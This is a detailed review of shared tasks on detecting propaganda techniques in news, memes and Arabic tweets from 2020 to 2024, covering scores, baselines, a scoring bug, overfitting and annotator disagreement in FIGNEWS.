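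The aschern team came second in technique naming and third in span finding. *aschern at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Chernyavskiy, Ilvovsky and Nakov, 2020) lists what each step added to the score. Nakov also helped organise the competition. In span finding, the team's RoBERTa model scored 47.8 on the development set. Adding the CRF raised the score by a point, and combining two models and tidying punctuation at the edges of spans brought it to 49.9.

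In technique naming, RoBERTa alone scored 62.18 and the finished system 68.10. Well over half of that gain came from one hand-written rule for repetition, which compared each phrase with the other phrases in the test file, ignoring punctuation, common words and word endings. If a phrase matched at least two others, the system labelled it repetition. If it matched none, the system ruled repetition out unless the model gave that label a probability of at least 99%.

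This rule added 3.6 points, but it works only because the organisers supplied the gold spans. Annotators had marked both the original phrase and each repeat, so two matching phrases in the file were a strong hint that they had been labelled as repetition. The organisers also listed a phrase twice when it had two techniques, and the team used this to determine how many to name. Both hints inflate the naming scores, because neither is available outside the competition.

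Another step in the list relates to the concern that systems might just learn a few websites' favourite insults. When a phrase had already appeared in the training data, the system raised the odds of the technique it was labelled with there. This added only 0.1 points, though RoBERTa may already have memorised such phrases.

The UTMN team avoided neural networks to save computing power and still scored 37.71 in span finding, about 14 points behind Hitachi.

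### The scores and the scoring bug

After the competition, the organisers found a bug in the scoring software that affected both tasks. They recalculated the results, published them in an appendix to the overview and asked people to cite the corrected results.

| Team | Spans, first published | Spans, corrected | Naming, first published | Naming, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitachi | 51.55 | 51.74 | 61.73 | 63.13 |
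| ApplicaAI | 49.15 | 49.88 | 62.07 | 63.74 |
| aschern | 49.10 | 49.59 | 62.01 | 63.30 |
| Baseline | 0.31 | 0.32 | 25.20 | 25.20 |

The organisers don't say what the bug was. The misprinted formula can't be the whole explanation, because the bug also changed the naming scores, which don't depend on the length of any span. About half of the teams have the same naming score before and after the correction, while the three leaders gained between 1.3 and 1.7 points. This is a guess, but an error in how the software treated phrases with two techniques would produce this pattern, since it would affect only teams that gave two different answers for such a phrase. These phrases make up about 1.8% of the annotations, which roughly matches the size of the leaders' gains.

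The correction left the top three in the same order, so it matters mainly for later comparisons. The old figure of 62.07 is still in the main tables of the overview and in the aschern paper, where it is easy to copy. Compared with that figure, a newer system that scored 63 with the repaired software would appear to beat the 2020 winner by about a point, when it had actually scored lower.

Da San Martino and colleagues conclude that span finding was easier than technique naming, because every team beat the baseline in span finding and some failed to in naming. This doesn't follow, because the naming baseline was much stronger. It used the length of the phrase, which is a real clue to the technique, and scored 25.20, while the random baseline for span finding scored 0.32.

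### Which techniques the systems could recognise

The table lists ApplicaAI's corrected naming scores next to the share of gold spans that its span-finding system missed completely on the development set. The last column gives the number of examples on which that share is based.

| Technique | Naming F1, test set | Spans missed, development set | Examples, development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 78.3 | 29% | 325 |
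| Name calling, labelling | 75.8 | 33% | 183 |
| Flag-waving | 70.5 | 9% | 87 |
| Slogans | 59.0 | 30% | 40 |
| Repetition | 58.8 | 40% | 145 |
| Doubt | 56.2 | 51% | 66 |
| Black-and-white fallacy | 51.0 | 45% | 22 |
| Appeal to authority | 48.2 | 35% | 14 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 47.1 | 25% | 44 |
| Thought-terminating cliché | 39.2 | 35% | 17 |
| Exaggeration, minimisation | 36.6 | 39% | 68 |
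| Whataboutism, straw man, red herring | 28.1 | 48% | 29 |
| Causal oversimplification | 22.7 | 44% | 18 |
| Bandwagon, reductio ad Hitlerum | 8.3 | 80% | 5 |

Systems mostly scored higher on common techniques than on rare ones, but the number of examples doesn't fully explain the scores. Flag-waving has only slightly more examples than exaggeration, yet its score was almost twice as high. It tends to contain recognisable words, such as "American people", whereas exaggeration can take any form. The lowest-scoring techniques are mostly faults of reasoning, which a system can't recognise from wording alone. They include the two merged categories, so merging did not make those easy to detect. On one of these, bandwagon and reductio ad Hitlerum, the best team, PALI, reached 28.6.

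The overview's discussion of the results gives a different account of doubt. The organisers call it the hardest technique, with a best score of 17.78 even after they combined 13 systems. But their own tables give ApplicaAI 56.23 and Hitachi 63.43 for doubt, so the passage presumably refers to another technique.

ApplicaAI's official micro-F1 is 63.74, but its macro-F1, which gives rare and common techniques equal weight, is about 49. Ranking by macro-F1 would also change the order of teams further down. NoPropaganda came fourth with a micro-F1 of 59.83, but it scored zero on both merged categories and its macro-F1 is about 37. JUST came 15th with 55.36, but it recognised some examples of every technique and has a higher macro-F1, about 41.

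### From the development set to the test set

The two teams that led the public leaderboard for span finding did badly in the final ranking. The team syrapropa had the best score on the development set, 53.40, but finished 25th on the test set with 36.92. PALI fell from second with 52.35 to 18th with 40.73. The top three on the test set, Hitachi, ApplicaAI and aschern, had been fourth, third and fifth on the development set. The organisers suspect that the two leaders overfitted, tuning their systems to peculiarities of the 75 development articles. Something else may also have lowered syrapropa's score, because its recall dropped from 81% to 30%, far more than that of any top-three team.

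The organisers left the development set open for submissions after the competition, and QCRI planned a live leaderboard to track the state of the art. A set of articles that anyone can test a system on any number of times is poorly suited to tracking progress.

Overfitting does not explain everything that changed between the two sets. On the development set, the leading systems found a large share of the gold spans but also marked a lot of other text. On the test set, Hitachi's precision rose from 42 to 56 and its recall fell from 62 to 48, and the scores of ApplicaAI and aschern moved in the same directions. The heavier labelling of the test articles would have this effect, because when annotators mark more of the text, more of a system's detections are correct but it also misses more of what they marked.

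This may also be why the organisers could beat Hitachi, the winner of span finding, by pooling systems. They counted a character as propaganda if any of the top two or three systems had marked it. This was less precise than Hitachi's system alone, but it raised recall enough to give a higher F1. When they kept only characters that both of the top two had marked, precision rose to about 67 and recall fell sharply.

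Da San Martino and colleagues report that a majority vote of the top three systems scored 63.63 in technique naming. The organisers calculated this before they fixed the bug, when ApplicaAI's score was 62.07 rather than the corrected 63.74, so the vote scored about a point and a half higher. They chose which systems to combine after seeing the test results, which somewhat inflates the combinations' scores. Still, the leading systems were already ensembles, and their mistakes differed enough for a further round of voting to help.

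## Competitions on memes, 2021 and 2024

SemEval's 2021 task on persuasion techniques replaced news articles with memes, which its organisers defined as photographs with a short text on top. A technique can appear in the text, in the image, or only in the combination of the two, so even a perfect analysis of the text can miss it.

Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 6*, give the example of a meme attacking Ilhan Omar, a Democratic member of the US Congress. Its words contain loaded language ("HATE") and name calling ("TERRORIST"), which a system can find without the picture. The picture shows that the words are a dialogue and that Omar is the target. Together, the words and picture also contain a smear, which is an attack on somebody's reputation, and reductio ad Hitlerum, because the meme discredits hating Donald Trump as something that terrorists do. The organisers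 found neither technique clearly in the text alone, and found no technique in the picture alone.

In other memes, the picture is enough to convey the propaganda, even without a caption. One links two Republican politicians to communism by placing a hammer and sickle over their photographs.

### How the organisers labelled the 2021 memes

The organisers collected 950 English memes from 26 public Facebook groups, 23 of them about American and Canadian politics and the rest about subjects such as vaccines, COVID-19 and gender equality. They left out cartoons, charts, and images in which either the text or the picture contributed almost nothing. These exclusions suit a test of how well systems combine text and pictures, but they probably make pictures matter more in this dataset than in an average Facebook feed.

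The list of techniques grew to 22. It restored all 18 from the 2019 news corpus and added smears and glittering generalities (words or symbols that the audience already values, such as "freedom"). These 20 can appear in text or images. The other two, appeal to strong emotions and transfer (projecting the good or bad qualities of one thing onto another), apply only to images.

The labelling had five steps:

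1. Annotators discarded unsuitable memes and corrected the text that software had extracted from the images.
2. Three annotators separately marked the techniques in the text, without the picture.
3. The whole team of six met to settle the text labels.
4. Three annotators looked at the complete meme, with the agreed text labels beside it, and added techniques that needed the picture.
5. The six met again to settle the labels for the whole meme.

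Counting each technique once per meme, the team found 1,642 instances in the text alone and 2,488 with the picture included. Smears rose from 263 to 602, but loaded language only from 489 to 492.

The organisers used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, to compare each annotator's labels with the final ones. The three annotators scored 0.83, 0.91 and 0.56, an average of 0.77. Each annotator had helped to write the final labels, so these scores, like the higher ones for the news corpus, don't measure agreement between annotators.

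### The 2021 results

Twenty-two teams submitted answers to at least one of three subtasks. The table gives micro-F1 on the 0-to-100 scale.

| Subtask | Teams | Winner | Winner's F1 | Always the most common technique | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming techniques in the text | 16 | MinD | 59.3 | 37.4 | 6.4 |
| Finding and naming spans in the text | 8 | Volta | 48.2 | not reported | 1.0 |
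| Naming techniques in the whole meme | 15 | Alpha | 58.1 | 35.4 | 7.1 |

Volta's score of 48.2 is nearly double the 24.9 that was the best score for finding and naming techniques in news articles in 2019. However, the meme texts average only 18 words, so a system has far less text to search.

The baseline of 35.4 for whole memes, which labels every meme "smears", is probably too high. *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues, 2021), which presents the dataset, reports 29.0 for the same baseline on a test set of the same size. Two participants' papers support the lower figure. *MinD at SemEval-2021 Task 6* (Tian, Gui and colleagues, 2021) reports a precision of 53.48% and a recall of 95.24% for smears, which fits 100 correct predictions out of 187, with 105 memes containing smears. *Alpha at SemEval-2021 Task 6* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2021) counts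 523 labels in the 200 test memes. Always answering "smears" would then score 2 × 105 / (200 + 523), or 29.0%.

By the same arithmetic, MinD, which came second on whole memes, labelled 187 of the 200 memes as smears. It was evidently much better at using words than pictures. It found only 9% of transfer and 5% of appeals to strong emotions, the two techniques that exist only in pictures. Tian and colleagues blame a lack of training examples, but the system had 61 and 68 examples of these techniques and found 42% of flag-waving with only 36.

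Ranking by macro-F1 would again have changed the order. LT3-UGent came 14th of 15 on whole memes with a micro-F1 of 33.2, but its macro-F1 of 26.4 was second only to Alpha's 27.3.

### Ten thousand memes and three surprise languages

The task returned in 2024 with more than ten times as many English memes. Dimitrov, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 4*, describe a set of 10,000, with 7,000 for training and 1,500 for testing. They also collected memes in Bulgarian, Macedonian and Arabic, mostly from Facebook and some from Instagram. They gave teams no training data in these languages, which they didn't announce until the test phase. Of the 153 teams that registered, 48 submitted answers. Arabic memes also featured in another competition that year, ArAIEval.

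The organisers kept the 22 techniques and the labelling procedure, and had a linguist review samples of the English labels. They call agreement between annotators high but give no figure. They dropped the span-finding subtask and added a yes-or-no one with its own set of 2,250 English memes. They labelled a meme "propagandistic" if it contained any technique and "non-propagandistic" if not. In 2021 Dimitrov and colleagues had refused to label memes as propaganda on that basis, because a technique alone doesn't prove intent.

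### Partial credit for the right branch

For the two naming subtasks, the organisers arranged the techniques in a hierarchy. The top level has three categories from classical rhetoric: ethos (appeals to character), pathos (appeals to emotion) and logos (appeals to reason). Logos divides into justification and reasoning, and reasoning divides into distraction and simplification. The techniques are at the bottom, and a system can output a broader category when its confidence in a specific technique is low.

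The score, hierarchical F1, adds to each label all the categories above it, then calculates precision and recall on these longer lists:

hierarchical precision = labels on both lists / labels on the system's list

hierarchical recall = labels on both lists / labels on the gold list

If a meme's only technique is causal oversimplification, the gold list is causal oversimplification, simplification, reasoning and logos. The table shows the scores different answers would get.

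| System's answer | System's list | Precision | Recall | Hierarchical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal oversimplification | the same four labels | 4/4 | 4/4 | 100 |
| "Simplification" | simplification, reasoning, logos | 3/3 | 3/4 | 86 |
| Black-and-white fallacy | black-and-white fallacy, simplification, reasoning, logos | 3/4 | 3/4 | 75 |
| Straw man | straw man, distraction, reasoning, logos | 2/4 | 2/4 | 50 |
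| A technique found only under pathos | no label in common | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under ordinary F1, only the first answer would earn any credit. The task's scoring rule also gives credit for close answers, which seems reasonable when the techniques overlap so much, but this rewards caution too. On this meme, a system that has narrowed the answer to the three techniques under simplification (the third is the thought-terminating cliché) should name one only if it gives that technique a probability of at least 43%. Otherwise, "simplification" has the higher expected score.

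### Scores by language

The table gives the winning score in each language, with the published baseline in brackets. The naming scores are hierarchical F1 and the yes-or-no scores are macro-F1. The last column gives the macro-F1 for answering "propagandistic" every time, calculated from the label counts.

| Language | Naming, text only | Naming, whole meme | Yes or no | Always "propagandistic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
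| English | 75.2 (36.9) | 74.6 (44.7) | 81.0 (25.0) | 40.0 |
| Bulgarian | 56.8 (28.4) | 62.7 (50.0) | 67.1 (16.7) | 44.4 |
| Macedonian | 51.2 (30.7) | 63.7 (55.5) | 68.6 (9.1) | 47.4 |
| Arabic | 47.6 (35.9) | 52.6 (48.6) | 61.5 (22.7) | 41.4 |

The published baseline scores for the yes-or-no task are what a program would get by always answering "non-propagandistic", although Dimitrov and colleagues describe the baseline as always giving the most common label, "propagandistic". In Macedonian, for instance, the baseline is right on 10% of the memes, and 10 of the 100 memes were non-propagandistic. The organisers report that all 14 teams beat the baseline in Macedonian, but six of them scored lower than a program that always answered "propagandistic" would have.

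On whole memes, the baseline is hard to beat because it always predicts "smears", and 85% of the Macedonian memes contain a smear. Four of seven teams beat it in Bulgarian, three in Macedonian and two in Arabic.

Teams that did well in English often did worse in the other languages. The team 914isthebest won the English text subtask by five points but came 11th in Bulgarian, 14th in Macedonian and 13th in Arabic, where it beat the baseline by 0.1. At least a third of the teams translated the memes into English, and translation can easily lose the tone of an insult or slogan. Differences between the memes also contribute to the drop. The Transfer technique appears in 23% of the English memes and in none of the Arabic ones.

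### How the winners worked

MinD won the 2021 text subtask by averaging five BERT-type language models. It trained them on the 2020 news corpus before the memes because there were only 687 training memes. On the 63 development memes, training on the news articles first raised RoBERTa's score from 60.7 to 64.8 and XLNet's from 55.7 to 61.5, but slightly lowered the scores of two other models. MinD also labelled a text as repetition if a two-word phrase occurred more than three times, but every such label in the test was wrong. The repetition rule that had worked in 2020 relied on marked phrases, which MinD didn't have.

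Alpha, the winner on whole memes, combined three models that took both text and pictures as input. Two were versions of DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, with added features from image-recognition networks. The third, ERNIE-ViL, had already been trained on a large collection of captioned pictures.

The classifiers at the top of the 2024 tables were often the same kind. 914isthebest averaged four RoBERTa models and one DeBERTa. What had changed was the help they got from large language models:

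- 914isthebest used GPT-3.5 to produce extra training examples.
- LMEME, which tied for first place on the English yes-or-no subtask, had a large language model write background notes for a smaller classifier.
- BCAmirs, first on whole memes in all three surprise languages, had GPT-4 describe each meme in words.

The team OtterlyObsessedWithSemantics built its classifier on top of a large language model, with layers that followed the technique hierarchy. It translated the memes with GPT-4 and won the text subtask in all three surprise languages. Prompting alone was much weaker. A team that prompted a small model, Mistral 7B, with the definitions of the techniques came 30th of 32 in English.

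### How much the pictures added

Several teams tested the same kind of system with and without the picture, and the gains from adding it vary widely. The 2021 rows show micro-F1 and the 2024 rows show hierarchical F1, so only the changes within a row are comparable. The 2024 figures come from *BCAmirs at SemEval-2024 Task 4* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2024).

| Experiment | Text only | With the picture | Change |
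|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitrov and colleagues: BERT against VisualBERT, 2021 test set | 37.71 | 48.34 | +10.63 |
| Feng and colleagues: DeBERTa with features of detected objects, 2021 test set | 55.10 | 56.21 | +1.11 |
| Abaskohi and colleagues: RoBERTa with picture features, 2024 development set | 66.74 | 65.19 | −1.55 |
| The same with a GPT-4 caption instead | 66.74 | 69.91 | +3.17 |
| The same with both | 66.74 | 71.12 | +4.38 |

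Dimitrov and colleagues concluded from the gain of more than ten points that systems must combine text and pictures to detect propaganda in memes, but their text-only model was weak. Feng and colleagues scored 17 points more on the 2021 test memes with a better text model and no pictures, which would have placed third out of 15. Adding picture features then raised their score by about one point, or roughly six more correct labels out of 523. The joint model in the first row also had a lower macro-F1 than BERT alone (11.9 against 15.6), so its gain was on the common techniques.

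In 2024 the team HierarchyEverywhere won the English subtask on whole memes by four points with a system that used only the text. Such a system can apparently do well by learning which captions tend to accompany smears. But the same team came 16th of 19 on the yes-or-no subtask, where both joint winners used the pictures, and fell below the baseline on whole memes in all three surprise languages. Its English win therefore doesn't show that pictures are useless.

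Captioning the picture seems to work better than extracting features from it with an image network. Abaskohi and colleagues suggest that such networks recognise objects but not what the objects stand for, whereas GPT-4 can describe the metaphor. This is plausible, but GPT-4 also has information from its training about who the politicians are and what they have done. Some of the gain may come from that information rather than from the picture, which could be tested by having GPT-4 comment on the text alone.

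The overview of the 2024 task describes the BCAmirs entry as using both captions and an image network. According to Abaskohi and colleagues, that version wasn't ready in time, so they submitted one that used only text and captions. None of the winning entries on whole memes in the four languages therefore used an image network for the final classification, although GPT-4 had processed the images for three of the languages.

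### Why the two years' scores cannot be compared

The best score on English whole memes rose from 58.1 in 2021 to 74.6 in 2024, but the scoring rule also changed, which accounts for an unknown part of the increase. A program that always answers "smears" scores 29.0 under the 2021 rule and 44.7 under the 2024 rule, even though smears appear in about half of the memes in both cases. Its score rises mainly because the 2024 rule gives it credit for the broader categories that smears belong to when a meme contains some other attack on a person.

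The 2024 teams also had ten times as much training data, so higher scores would not necessarily mean better methods. The two test sets contain different memes, and neither overview reports a system tested on both.

Label frequencies also changed, despite the shared instructions. Annotators found appeal to authority in the text of 2% of the memes in 2021 and 13% in 2024. The black-and-white fallacy rose from 3% to 11%, and loaded language fell from 51% to 26%. The newer memes may have been different, or the annotators may have applied the definitions differently. In the second case, even rescoring the 2021 systems with hierarchical F1 would not make the results comparable.

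## The Arabic competitions, from 2022

A separate series of propaganda-detection competitions for Arabic began in 2022, although Arabic was only a surprise language in the 2024 meme task. Researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute led the series, which started with tweets and later added news paragraphs and memes. The table gives scores on the 0-to-100 scale.

| Year and job | Teams | Official measure | Baseline | Winner | Runner-up |
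|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, naming techniques in tweets | 14 | Micro-F1 | 7.9 (random) | NGU_CNLP, 64.9 | IITD, 60.9 |
| 2022, finding and naming spans in tweets | 3 | F1 with partial credit | 1.3 (random) | Pythoneers, 39.6 | IITD, 35.5 |
| 2023, yes or no, tweets and news | 14 | Micro-F1 | 65.8 (always "yes") | HTE, 76.3 | KnowTellConvince, 75.7 |
| 2023, naming techniques, tweets and news | 8 | Micro-F1 | 36.0 (always "loaded language") | UL & UM6P, 56.7 | rematchka, 56.6 |
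| 2024, finding and naming spans, tweets and news | 6 | F1 with partial credit | 1.5 (random) | CUET_sstm, 30.0 | Mela, 28.3 |
| 2024, yes or no, whole memes | 7 | Macro-F1 | 49.3 (random) | AlexUNLP-MZ, 80.5 | ASOS and CLTL, 79.8 |

### News tweets, 2022

The first edition ran at WANLP, a workshop on Arabic language processing. Alam, Mubarak and colleagues describe a set of 930 tweets in *Overview of the WANLP 2022 Shared Task on Propaganda Detection in Arabic* (2022). The tweets came from the top two news sources in each Arab country and from five international broadcasters, such as BBC Arabic and Russia Today. The English news corpus, by contrast, came mostly from outlets that a ratings website had called propagandistic.

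Annotators looked for 20 techniques, made up of the 18 from the English corpus plus smears and glittering generalities. Three people marked each tweet separately, then met a consolidator to settle the gold labels. This produced 1,942 instances, or about two per tweet. Techniques were more frequent than in the English test articles of 2020, which had 27 instances per 1,000 words. At that rate, two instances would take more than 70 words, which is more than most tweets can hold. News organisations may put their most emotive wording into tweets, or these annotators may have applied the labels more readily. Figures for agreement between annotators would help to decide between these explanations, but the organisers didn't publish any for this edition or the two that followed.

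Loaded language and name calling make up 69% of the instances. Bandwagon, straw man and reductio ad Hitlerum never occur.

NGU_CNLP won the naming task with an ensemble built on AraBERT, a BERT model pre-trained on Arabic text. It scored 64.9, against 7.9 for a random baseline, which is a very weak comparison. CNLP-NITS-PP and AraBEM, two of the three teams tied for third place with a micro-F1 of 60.2, also had the same macro-F1 (6.8). This would happen if both gave every tweet the same one or two common labels, in which case a fixed answer was enough for third place. iCompass, which came fifth, had the best macro-F1, 19.1.

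Pythoneers won the span task by adding a conditional random field to AraBERT, much as the leading teams had done with English models in 2020.

### Tweets and news paragraphs, 2023

In 2023 the series took the name ArAIEval and added news paragraphs to the tweets, giving 2,427 texts for training, 259 for development and 503 for testing (Hasanain, Alam and colleagues, *ArAIEval Shared Task*, 2023). The paragraphs came from AraFacts, a collection of claims that Arabic fact-checking websites had examined, with links to pages that repeated or rebutted each claim. Disputed stories are therefore probably more common in this data than in ordinary news.

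The organisers replaced the list of techniques with a list of 23 from a multilingual SemEval competition held the same year. Three annotators again worked separately, and two consolidators then reviewed their annotations.

In the yes-or-no task, the correct answer was "yes" if a text contained any technique. HTE got 384 of the 503 test texts right, three more than the runner-up and 53 more than a program that always answered "yes". Techniques appeared in 79% of the training texts but only 66% of the test texts, so a system that had learned how common they were would have answered "yes" too often. One team, ReDASPersuasion, had the same scores as the program that always answered "yes".

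HTE fine-tuned MARBERT, another Arabic variant of BERT, to detect techniques and tell tweets from news at the same time. The team expected the second task to help the model learn how persuasive wording differs between the two.

In the naming task, UL & UM6P beat rematchka by less than a tenth of a point. UL & UM6P used a version of AraBERT further trained on tweets, with a loss function meant for data in which most labels are absent from most texts. By macro-F1, rematchka would have won, 25.0 to 21.6. Both figures are low because systems missed most of the rare techniques. Appeal to popularity, for instance, had two training examples and one test example. The organisers counted "no technique" as a 24th label, so the scores also include credit for recognising text that uses none.

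The best micro-F1 for naming techniques fell from 64.9 in 2022 to 56.7, and Hasanain and colleagues conclude that the task was much more challenging than in 2022, though they add that the datasets may not be exactly comparable. The best macro-F1 rose from 19.1 to 25.0. Since the texts and the list of labels both changed, neither difference shows whether systems got better or worse.

A separate task on detecting disinformation in tweets about COVID-19 had a winning score of 90.5, against 76.5 for always answering "not disinformation".

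### Spans and memes, 2024

Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *ArAIEval Shared Task*, brought back the span-finding task with a much larger dataset of about 9,000 tweets and news paragraphs, including new tweets about the war in Gaza. The organisers chose and labelled the paragraphs in the same way as for ArPro, an earlier dataset of 8,000 paragraphs with spans marked for the same 23 techniques. Some of the new paragraphs again came from AraFacts, and others came from a collection of 600,000 articles by more than 400 news outlets, a much broader range of publishers than in the English corpus.

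The labels were more unevenly distributed than before. Loaded language and name calling made up 70% of the instances in the training set and 80% of the 2,313 in the test set. Slogans had 190 examples in the training set but only seven in the test set.

The winner, CUET_sstm, fine-tuned Arabic-BERT and created extra training examples by replacing words with synonyms. Mela came within two points of it using multilingual BERT, which is not specific to Arabic. The first four teams scored between 25.4 and 30.0, and the other two scored 12.3 and 7.8. Generating extra examples did not guarantee a good score, since SussexAI, one of the bottom two, had done so for the rare techniques.

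The memes came from ArMeme, a dataset collected from Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and Pinterest. Three annotators judged whether each meme was propagandistic, and the majority decided the label. Of the 3,062 memes in the competition, 862 (28%) were labelled propagandistic, although the text of the overview gives the share as 40%. The annotators judged each meme as a whole, whereas in the SemEval meme task of the same year a single technique was enough to make a meme "propagandistic".

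Teams could classify the memes from the text, the picture or both. Three teams did all three.

| Team | Text only | Picture only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexUNLP-MZ | 78.7 | 65.9 | 80.5 |
| CLTL | 77.9 | 71.1 | 79.8 |
| MemeMind | 74.6 | 66.4 | 79.7 |

As with the English memes, adding the image improved a good text model only slightly. The two teams with the best text scores improved by about two points when they added it, and MemeMind improved by five. AlexUNLP-MZ's winning system combined BLOOMZ, a multilingual language model, with an image-recognition network.

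### Why one competition produced both 80 and 30

The best scores in 2024 were 80.5 for judging whether memes were propagandistic and 30.0 for finding and naming spans. These scores can't be directly compared to show how well systems understood memes and news, because a yes-or-no answer can be right even if the system has missed most of the techniques, whereas every missed span lowers recall.

Random guessing also scores far higher on a yes-or-no question. It scored 49.3 on the memes and 1.5 on the spans. As a rough adjustment for this, the winner covered 62% of the distance from the random score to 100 on the memes and 29% on the spans. The gap is smaller on this basis but still large, and it reflects differences in the material, the measure and the amount of training data as well as the difficulty of the task.

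The earlier editions allow a cleaner comparison because teams did two tasks on the same texts. In 2023 the team HTE scored 76.3 for deciding whether a text contained a technique and 54.1 for naming the techniques. In 2022 three teams both named the techniques in tweets and marked where they appeared.

| Team | Naming techniques | Finding and naming spans | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGU_CNLP | 64.9 | 23.2 | 41.7 |
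| IITD | 60.9 | 35.5 | 25.4 |
| Pythoneers | 60.2 | 39.6 | 20.6 |

All three teams scored more than 20 points lower when they also had to locate the techniques, but the size of the drop varied by system. NGU_CNLP was best at naming the techniques and worst at locating them, for which it had built a different model, so the drop partly reflects how well each team solved each task.

### What makes Arabic harder

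The most obvious difficulty was the lack of labelled text. In 2022 teams had 504 training tweets, whereas English teams in 2020 had 371 full-length articles with 6,128 labelled snippets. Some teams tried to make up the difference by translating the English news corpus into Arabic, including NGU_CNLP, which experimented with this for its winning system. But Mittal and Nakov (2022), in *IITD at the WANLP 2022 Shared Task*, found that adding the English corpus didn't help their system, whether they translated it or not. Translation is especially awkward for spans, because the marked phrase can move or change length, and somebody then has to find its new boundaries. The translated examples also cover the English outlets' subjects.

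Written Arabic attaches many short words to their neighbours, so that "and they will write it", for example, is a single word. Language models divide words into smaller pieces called tokens and normally label each token separately, so a model can put one part of a word inside a span and another part outside it. English models split words too, so they have the same problem to a lesser degree. Abir and Oflazer (2024), in *Nullpointer at ArAIEval Shared Task*, tried two remedies with AraBERT. One labelled each token and then derived a single label for the word. The other merged the model's representations of the word's tokens and then labelled the word. Their team came fourth in the span task, with a score of 25.4.

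Arabic spelling also varies, since writers often use different forms of the same letter and can include or leave out the marks for short vowels. AraBEM reduced the variants to one standard form before training. CNLP-NITS-PP made new training examples by substituting the roots and stems of words in existing tweets.

Dialects should be another obstacle, since everyday Arabic differs a great deal between, say, Morocco and Iraq. The competitions provide little evidence about this, because most of the texts came from news organisations, which usually write in Modern Standard Arabic, and the organisers didn't report scores by dialect. In both 2023 and 2024, they listed dialects as a topic for future editions.

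It is therefore unclear how much any of these difficulties lowered the scores. Measuring their effects would require training the same system on similar amounts of English and Arabic text with labels of similar quality, which the competitions weren't designed to do.

### FIGNEWS 2024, a competition for annotators

In FIGNEWS 2024, the teams labelled texts instead of building software, and the organisers scored their labelling. Zaghouani, Jarrar and colleagues collected public Facebook posts about Gaza that verified accounts published between 7 October 2023 and the end of January 2024 (*The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives*, 2024). They picked ten moments in the war and selected the posts with the most likes, shares and comments, 3,000 each in Arabic, English, French, Hebrew and Hindi. Teams received machine translations into English and Arabic but weren't told who had published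 a post or when.

Each team wrote its own guidelines and labelled at least 2,000 posts, using 200 of them to measure agreement between its members. The propaganda task had four labels ("propaganda", "not propaganda", "unclear" and "not applicable"), and the bias task had seven, including "unbiased", "biased against Palestine" and "biased against Israel". Seventeen teams met the requirements, 16 for bias and six for propaganda, and together produced 129,800 labels.

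The organisers ranked teams on the quality of their guidelines, the agreement within the team, the number of posts labelled and how similar their labels were to other teams'. Half of the guidelines score came from an eight-item checklist, with items such as whether the guidelines gave examples and covered difficult cases, and half came from the team's internal agreement. The table gives the results for propaganda, with agreement measured by kappa.

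| Team | Checklist items met | Kappa within the team | Kappa with other teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLPColab | 7 | 0.699 | 0.215 |
| Sina | 3 | 0.653 | 0.125 |
| The CyberEquity Lab | 5 | 0.335 | 0.221 |
| Bias Bluff Busters | 7 | 0.315 | 0.202 |
| Sahara Pioneers | 7 | 0.279 | 0.187 |
| Narrative Navigators | 8 | 0.128 | 0.194 |
| Average | | 0.401 | 0.191 |

The results for bias were similar, with average kappas of 0.445 within teams and 0.219 between them. The organisers had hoped for at least 0.6 within each team. Two of the six propaganda teams and three of the 16 bias teams reached that.

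Agreement within a team poorly predicted its agreement with others. Sina's members agreed well with one another, but their labels differed most from those of other teams. Members of Narrative Navigators agreed slightly more with outsiders than with one another, although the two figures come from different posts. A high kappa within a team can come from clear rules, but also from a shared outlook or a habit of choosing the same label in doubtful cases.

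Thorough guidelines didn't reliably produce agreement either. Narrative Navigators met every item on the checklist but had the lowest kappa. Among the bias teams, the five with full marks for their guidelines averaged 0.35, below the overall average. The checklist recorded whether the guidelines covered the right subjects, not whether annotators could apply them.

These figures matter for the other competitions because gold labels normally come from a single group of annotators. A program that perfectly copied one FIGNEWS team's annotators would have had an average F1 of about 56 for the "propaganda" label when scored against another team's labels. ArAIEval's annotators all worked from the same guidelines, so this isn't an upper limit on scores there, but it suggests that a second group with its own guidelines could have produced rather different gold labels.

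The annotators' views may also have affected the labels. Across all teams, 29% of the bias labels were "biased against Palestine" and 11% were "biased against Israel". In *GroningenAnnotatesGaza at the FIGNEWS 2024 Shared Task*, Khatib, Gemelli and colleagues reported that 42% of their own team's labels were "biased against Palestine". Posts that many teams considered biased against Palestine were usually also considered propaganda by many teams (a correlation of 0.74). The link was much weaker for bias against Israel (0.15).

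Differences between the posts may explain part of this. For example, the Hebrew posts had almost twice as many "propaganda" labels as "not propaganda" labels, while the other languages had slightly fewer. But annotators could see which language a post came from, and Zaghouani and colleagues suggest that this could have influenced them. They also acknowledge that the teams chose to take part and might already have had opinions about the subject. About half of the annotators were native speakers of Arabic and nearly a third of Urdu, and Hebrew isn't among the native languages listed. The 2019 finding that people overlook propaganda they agree with might explain the pattern, but the data can't separate that explanation from real differences between the posts.

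Two organisers, Zaghouani and Jarrar, also had a possible conflict of interest because they co-authored the papers by Narrative Navigators and Sina, teams that each placed in the top three of at least one ranking. This would hardly matter for most rankings, which came from a formula, but the organisers themselves judged the guidelines against the checklist.

### After 2024

ArAIEval didn't run in 2025. Its *Shared Task Archive* has no entry for that year, and the *Proceedings of The Third Arabic Natural Language Processing Conference* (2025) contain no shared task on propaganda. Three of ArAIEval's organisers instead helped run MAHED, a task on hope and hate in Arabic text and memes. Researchers continued to produce Arabic propaganda datasets outside the competitions, including *MultiProSE* (2025), which also covers sentiment and emotion.

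The series returned in 2026 as ArGuard, with no propaganda task. According to ACL's *ArGuard 2026 Shared Task at ArabicNLP 2026*, its two tracks are detecting hateful memes and detecting harmful prompts to large language models. The call for participation lists dialects, sarcasm and switching between languages among the challenges, so the organisers have taken up dialect, but not for propaganda detection.

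## Multilingual news competitions, 2023 to 2025

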